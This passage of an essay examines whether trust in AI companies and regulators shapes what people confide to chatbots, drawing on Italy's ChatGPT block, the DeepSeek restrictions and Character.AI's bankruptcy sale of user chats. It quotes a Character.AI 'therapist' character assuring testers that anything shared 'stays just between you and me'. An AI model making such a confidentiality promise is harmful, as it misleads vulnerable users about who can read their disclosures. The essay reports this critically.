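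All the images came from users who had not opted out of training. Malki's participants worried a lot about hackers leaking their chats and very little about training, as if the two were separate, but here the training setting determined whose images could leak. No user could have expected a leak to happen this way, and OpenAI apparently did not expect it either. Trust in a frontier developer has to cover this kind of event, unlike trust in a bus company, which does not run experimental agents on its passengers' records.

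None of these episodes visibly slowed ChatGPT's growth. King and colleagues report 700 million users in August 2025, and Cox reports more than 900 million by 2026, an increase of at least 29%. But this growth doesn't rule out a large reaction. If 35 million people (5% of the earlier total) had left in protest and 235 million others had joined, the total would still be 900 million. The totals also don't show whether the people who stayed told ChatGPT less.

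Traffic figures have the same limits. Christakis quotes estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb that, in early January 2026, ChatGPT received 64.5% of worldwide visits to AI chatbot websites, Gemini 21.5% and Claude 2.0%. The order matches neither Zou's trust rankings nor any obvious ranking by privacy terms. But a single snapshot doesn't show who switched, and free access, habit and Google's reach would all affect these shares.

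Advertising should eventually provide better evidence, because users on the Free and Go plans can turn off personalisation. OpenAI presumably knows how many have, but it has not published the figure. PPC Land reports that the company had an internal target of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for 2026, so it evidently did not expect adverts to drive most of those users away.

### Why trust may be easier to give

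Everything so far suggests that people should find a frontier developer harder to trust than a transport operator, but there are also reasons they might find it easier. Zou suggests that ChatGPT and Gemini benefit from being well known, whereas most of the British travellers had never heard of the app they were considering. People can also see an assistant's usefulness within seconds and for free, whereas they have to change how they travel before they see any benefit from a MaaS app. This difference may matter because, in the transport survey, trust explained almost nothing once expected benefit was taken into account.

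The strongest reason people confide in chatbots may be that no one seems to be listening. Christakis cites research finding that people disclose intimate things to chatbots at least as readily as to other people, because they feel anonymous and fear judgement less. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* felt "no shame or judgment" with the chatbot but could not help feeling judged by people, even when they were not judging. Another took problems to the chatbot to avoid wearing out friends and family.

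These people were hiding from those who knew them, which is different from trusting the provider. A contractor who sees no username doesn't know who they are. Someone might mind a sister knowing about a panic attack more than a stranger in an office reading about it. If so, human review would trouble such users less than one might expect. It would still trouble anyone who believes nobody reads the chats, and Cox's source thought most users believe this.

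Cost matters too. The researchers point out that a $20 monthly subscription can be far cheaper than weekly therapy, and several participants had stopped therapy because they could not afford it. Many knew about the privacy risks and used chatbots anyway. The researchers interpret this as a constrained choice, in which people accept the risks because they lack other support. If so, how much someone confides depends on need as well as trust, and a survey that measured only trust and concern would miss the role of need. But the study recruited 18 people who already used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, so it cannot show how many others, just as lonely or short of money, decided against it.

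Most of these participants had started with ordinary tasks such as emails and coursework, then drifted towards personal matters without really noticing, and one could not remember how it began. The donated ChatGPT histories do not clearly show this drift, since messages with personal information became slightly less common over time. But Zaman and Garimella's classifier counted a remark about a job and a confession of despair as one disclosure each, so the histories could have become more intimate without containing more disclosures. If drift is common, many people never decide at any one point to trust the company with their private lives, and asking them later whether they trust it may not explain what they have told it.

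The known harms have also been rare. The 53 leaked images come to about one for every 17 million of the 900 million users, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether any of them showed something private. OpenAI has said that its investigation could take months, so the count may rise. So far, the typical user has confided in an assistant for a year or two and noticed nothing bad. Brown's online shopper lost her fear of buying on the internet in much the same way, although she could check her card statement for signs of harm, which assistant users can't do.

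## Does trust in regulators affect what people share?

Users can rarely check whether a company keeps its promises about their chats, but a regulator sometimes can. Someone who expects regulators to punish misuse could therefore confide in an assistant without trusting the company. There is much less evidence for this idea than there is on trust in providers. No published study appears to have measured people's trust in regulators and compared it with what the same people told an AI assistant.

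### How the law could replace trust in a company

Suppose a user thinks there is a probability m that a company will misuse a chat, and a probability e that the law will prevent the misuse or put it right. The risk that remains is

m × (1 − e)

The table works this out for two invented users, one who trusts the company and one who doesn't.

| User's view of the company | Risk if the law works 10% of the time | Risk if the law works 80% of the time |
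|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of misuse | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 20% chance of misuse | 18% | 4% |

Confidence in the law lowers risk by 14 percentage points for a user who distrusts the company, but by only 1.4 for one who trusts it. If the mechanism is real, trust in regulators should matter most to people who distrust the company. A single average effect estimated from a survey could easily hide this difference.

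Perhaps few people distrust companies but trust the authorities. In the British transport survey, trust in commercial websites and trust in government websites were correlated at 0.52. If both scores follow a normal distribution, only about 16% of people would have below-average trust in commercial websites and above-average trust in government websites. That is about 50 of the 320 participants, too few to detect anything except a large effect.

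The values of e in the table are beliefs, which can be wrong. If a new law convinces the distrustful user that protection works 80% of the time when it works only 10% of the time, the user will act as if the risk were 4%, although it is 18%. The law would then increase sharing without making anyone safer, much as irrelevant reassurance did among the MIT students choosing digital wallets.

### What surveys ask about regulators

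Pollsters usually ask people how much they trust regulators, but not how that trust affects what they do. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% did. The figure was 89% in India and 22% in Greece, and Americans were about evenly split.

Such figures cannot show that trust in regulators makes people share. India and Greece also differ in age, income, language and enthusiasm for technology, any of which could affect how people use an assistant. Countries may also adopt strict privacy laws because their citizens are worried, in which case strong protection and high concern would occur together.

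The German survey cited by Herbert and colleagues is more relevant to this question because it measured people's confidence that companies obey the law. Most people used online services without full confidence in this, but the survey does not show whether the confident minority shared more. Someone who lacks full confidence can also still think that companies mostly comply.

None of the six surveys of AI users that measured concern or trust scored trust in regulators separately. The closest measure in the transport survey was trust in government websites, which added little to the survey's predictions.

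### Experiments that promise legal protection

The companion-robot experiment by Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux randomly varied whether the robot complied with the law, but the compliant robot also had safer settings and data storage, so we can't tell how much of its appeal came from legal compliance.

The evidence on official certification has a similar gap. Erlei and colleagues offered a label that guaranteed data would not leak, but people bid about as much when the only risk was a lottery unrelated to privacy. The experimenters also made the guarantee themselves and did not need to prove that they could enforce it.

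A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same assistant and the same accurate description of its data practices. Half the participants would also learn which authority can investigate the provider and what penalties it can impose. The researchers would compare what the two groups typed and check whether the information had more effect on people who had said beforehand that they distrusted the provider.

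### What Italy's block of ChatGPT can show

Without such an experiment, the best available evidence may come from official action. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. At the end of that month the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, blocked the service. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later, after dealing with several of the authority's objections. One of these, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Italy Fines OpenAI over ChatGPT Privacy Rules Breach*, concerned users' right to refuse the use of their data for training.

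*Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers, estimates that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the block. That figure may be too low, because the study counts developers who got round the block among those who lost access. If a quarter of that group got round it and lost no productivity, the fall among the rest would have been about 11.6% (8.7 / 0.75).

Some people did get round the block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) uses data from other countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without it. Compared with that estimate, use of Tor bridges rose significantly on the first working day after the block and stayed high. Tor is software that hides where a user is connecting from, and bridges are unlisted entry points that are harder to block. Use of Tor's ordinary, publicly listed relays rose only slightly.

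These people evidently wanted ChatGPT more than the Garante's protection. That fits the transport survey, where expected benefits outweighed everything else. But Tor users are a small, technically skilled group, and some may have opposed the block on principle. A person can also reach ChatGPT through Tor without telling it anything personal.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) examines Italy's ChatGPT block using daily data on Tor and on searches for virtual private networks in 25 EU countries from 13 March to 7 April 2023. ChatGPT had not yet returned to Italy by then, so the data cannot show how people reacted when it came back with new controls.

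Italians might have become more cautious after the block, because an official body thought the service unsafe, or more open after the service returned, if they assumed the same body had now checked it. Nobody appears to have measured whether they confided more or less afterwards.

Donated chat logs like those of Zaman and Garimella could still answer the question. Researchers could recruit early users in Italy and Spain and compare how often each group disclosed something personal before Italy's block and after ChatGPT returned. OpenAI gave users worldwide a switch for turning off chat history in April 2023, so a change found only among the Italians would more probably reflect the regulator's intervention than the new control. People who had deleted their old chats would be missing, though, and they may be the ones who cared most about privacy.

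### How the Italian case ended

The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024. According to the judgment of the Court of Rome (2026), the authority alleged that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach to it, had not shown a legal basis for training its models on personal data, and had not run an information campaign that the authority ordered in 2023. It also alleged that OpenAI had an inadequate privacy policy and no system for checking users' ages.

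OpenAI called the fine nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, implying revenue of somewhat more than €750,000. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision because, as PPC Land explains, it found that Italy had no authority to judge the company. The court did not clear OpenAI of the allegations. European data protection law generally gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment, and OpenAI had set one up in Ireland in 2024, after the events in question.

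Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled decision as the only final enforcement action of its kind under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A European who felt safe confiding in ChatGPT because regulators fine companies for misuse was therefore relying on a record that now has no surviving fine. The Garante's quick, provisional block did more than its long investigation, since the new controls followed the block.

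Those controls protect only people who use them, and most of Malki's British participants did not know they could opt out of training. A public campaign might have helped. The annulled decision had required one about how AI models are trained, but the court struck out that requirement along with the fine, according to *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) by Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that represented OpenAI.

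### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Authorities in several countries have acted against the Chinese assistant DeepSeek. Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered a block in January 2025. South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads suspended that February and allowed them again in April, after the company changed some of its practices.

The Korean case would suit a study of disclosure better than the Italian ones, because people who already had the app could keep using it. Researchers could have followed the same users through the warning, the suspension and the app's return, but no published study appears to have done so. Download and active-user counts would be a poor substitute, because the suspension itself stopped new downloads and people who kept the app might have shared less with it.

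DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so other companies can run the models on their own servers. Someone worried about Chinese access to their chats can use a version hosted outside China. Researchers could therefore test trust in the law fairly directly by giving participants the same model from the same kind of company and varying only the country whose law applies.

### The dispute over Character.AI's chats

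Regulators can also intervene after people have shared their data. Users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, confided in it heavily, although the company is not a frontier developer. Some discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters presented as therapists or doctors. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a message from a "therapist" character to consumer groups that were testing it: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A human therapist who broke such a promise could face professional and legal penalties, but a chatbot has no such duties, so users can hold only the company responsible.

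The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell all or substantially all of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Under American bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy forbids passing personal data to outsiders can sell that data only if the sale fits the policy, or if a court has considered the matter and found no breach of other laws. In the second case, an independent privacy ombudsman advises the court.

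The two sides therefore argued about what the policy had promised. The company maintained that the policy already allowed the transfer, as *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. The court later ordered the appointment after a coalition of states urged it to, according to the Oregon Department of Justice press release *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026).

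Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had also asked for nine conditions on any sale of Character.ai. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the draft contract included none of them. Smirks and Pangs, a company formed on 13 November, became the lead bidder a day later and signed a contract on 16 November. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the seller's promises about user consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed, and that the contract did not bind the buyer to any privacy rules after that.

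On 23 November, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, asked the court to reject these terms. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) sets out their case. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It also included IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. The buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could pass it on to a new owner without telling anyone. Yet the company's policy had said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

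The attorneys general also objected that the contract named no investors. The company then disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was backing the bidder, and the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). The states wanted the court to at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information from the sale (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

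Smirks and Pangs won the auction. The table compares its November contract with the result the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash figure comes from The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

| | Contract of 16 November | Result announced on 2 December |
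|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 million in cash, plus some liabilities | More than $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash |
| Adults' accounts and chats | Go to the buyer without further consent | Go to the buyer with the platform |
| Accounts registered to minors | Included | Excluded |
| Buyer's privacy duties | None in the contract | A general commitment to high privacy standards |

At the start of December, the sale still needed the court's approval at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December. The judge could add conditions, but the November contract required a court order that placed no obligations on the buyer beyond those it had accepted, so strict conditions might have ended the deal. A backup bidder was in place.

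The regulators won real protection for minors, whose accounts the company left out of the transfer. The company has not explained why, but the states had pressed for this, and federal law bars companies from sharing the personal information of children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. Adults who had trusted the authorities would have done less well, because about 19 million accounts, roughly nine in ten, were still due to change hands.

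Even the exclusion of minors may leave gaps. A 15-year-old who gave a false date of birth when signing up would count as an adult. The states' filing also covered chats that people wrote as minors, even if they are now adults, but the company's announcement refers only to the accounts of users under 18.

The company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer, pointing out that the new owner will run the same service and that users will keep their characters and chat histories. Someone attached to a character may well prefer this to losing everything. In terms of contextual integrity, the recipient of the data changes while the purpose stays roughly the same, and whether that is acceptable may depend on what the person had said. A user who had described an eating disorder to a "therapist" character might care much more about who owns the company than one who had written stories with a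 fictional pirate.

The law gave these users advocates and a hearing but did not require their consent. Under the November terms, a request to delete chats would also have been most useful before the sale closed, since the buyer would not have had to honour a later one. No figures appear to be available on how many users deleted their accounts after the bankruptcy became public. If many did, that would suggest that people act on the risk once they can see it, though the service's failure might have prompted them as much as concern for their secrets did.

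Deletion would not remove everything. The sale includes Character.AI's models, and if the company trained them on users' chats, they may retain some of what minors wrote, even though the minors' accounts are not part of the sale. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about personal information that developers take from the web. European law gives people the right to correct or withdraw such information, but they lose that control once developers have trained a model on it. Lawyers still disagree about whether information stored in a model counts as a copy of the personal data.
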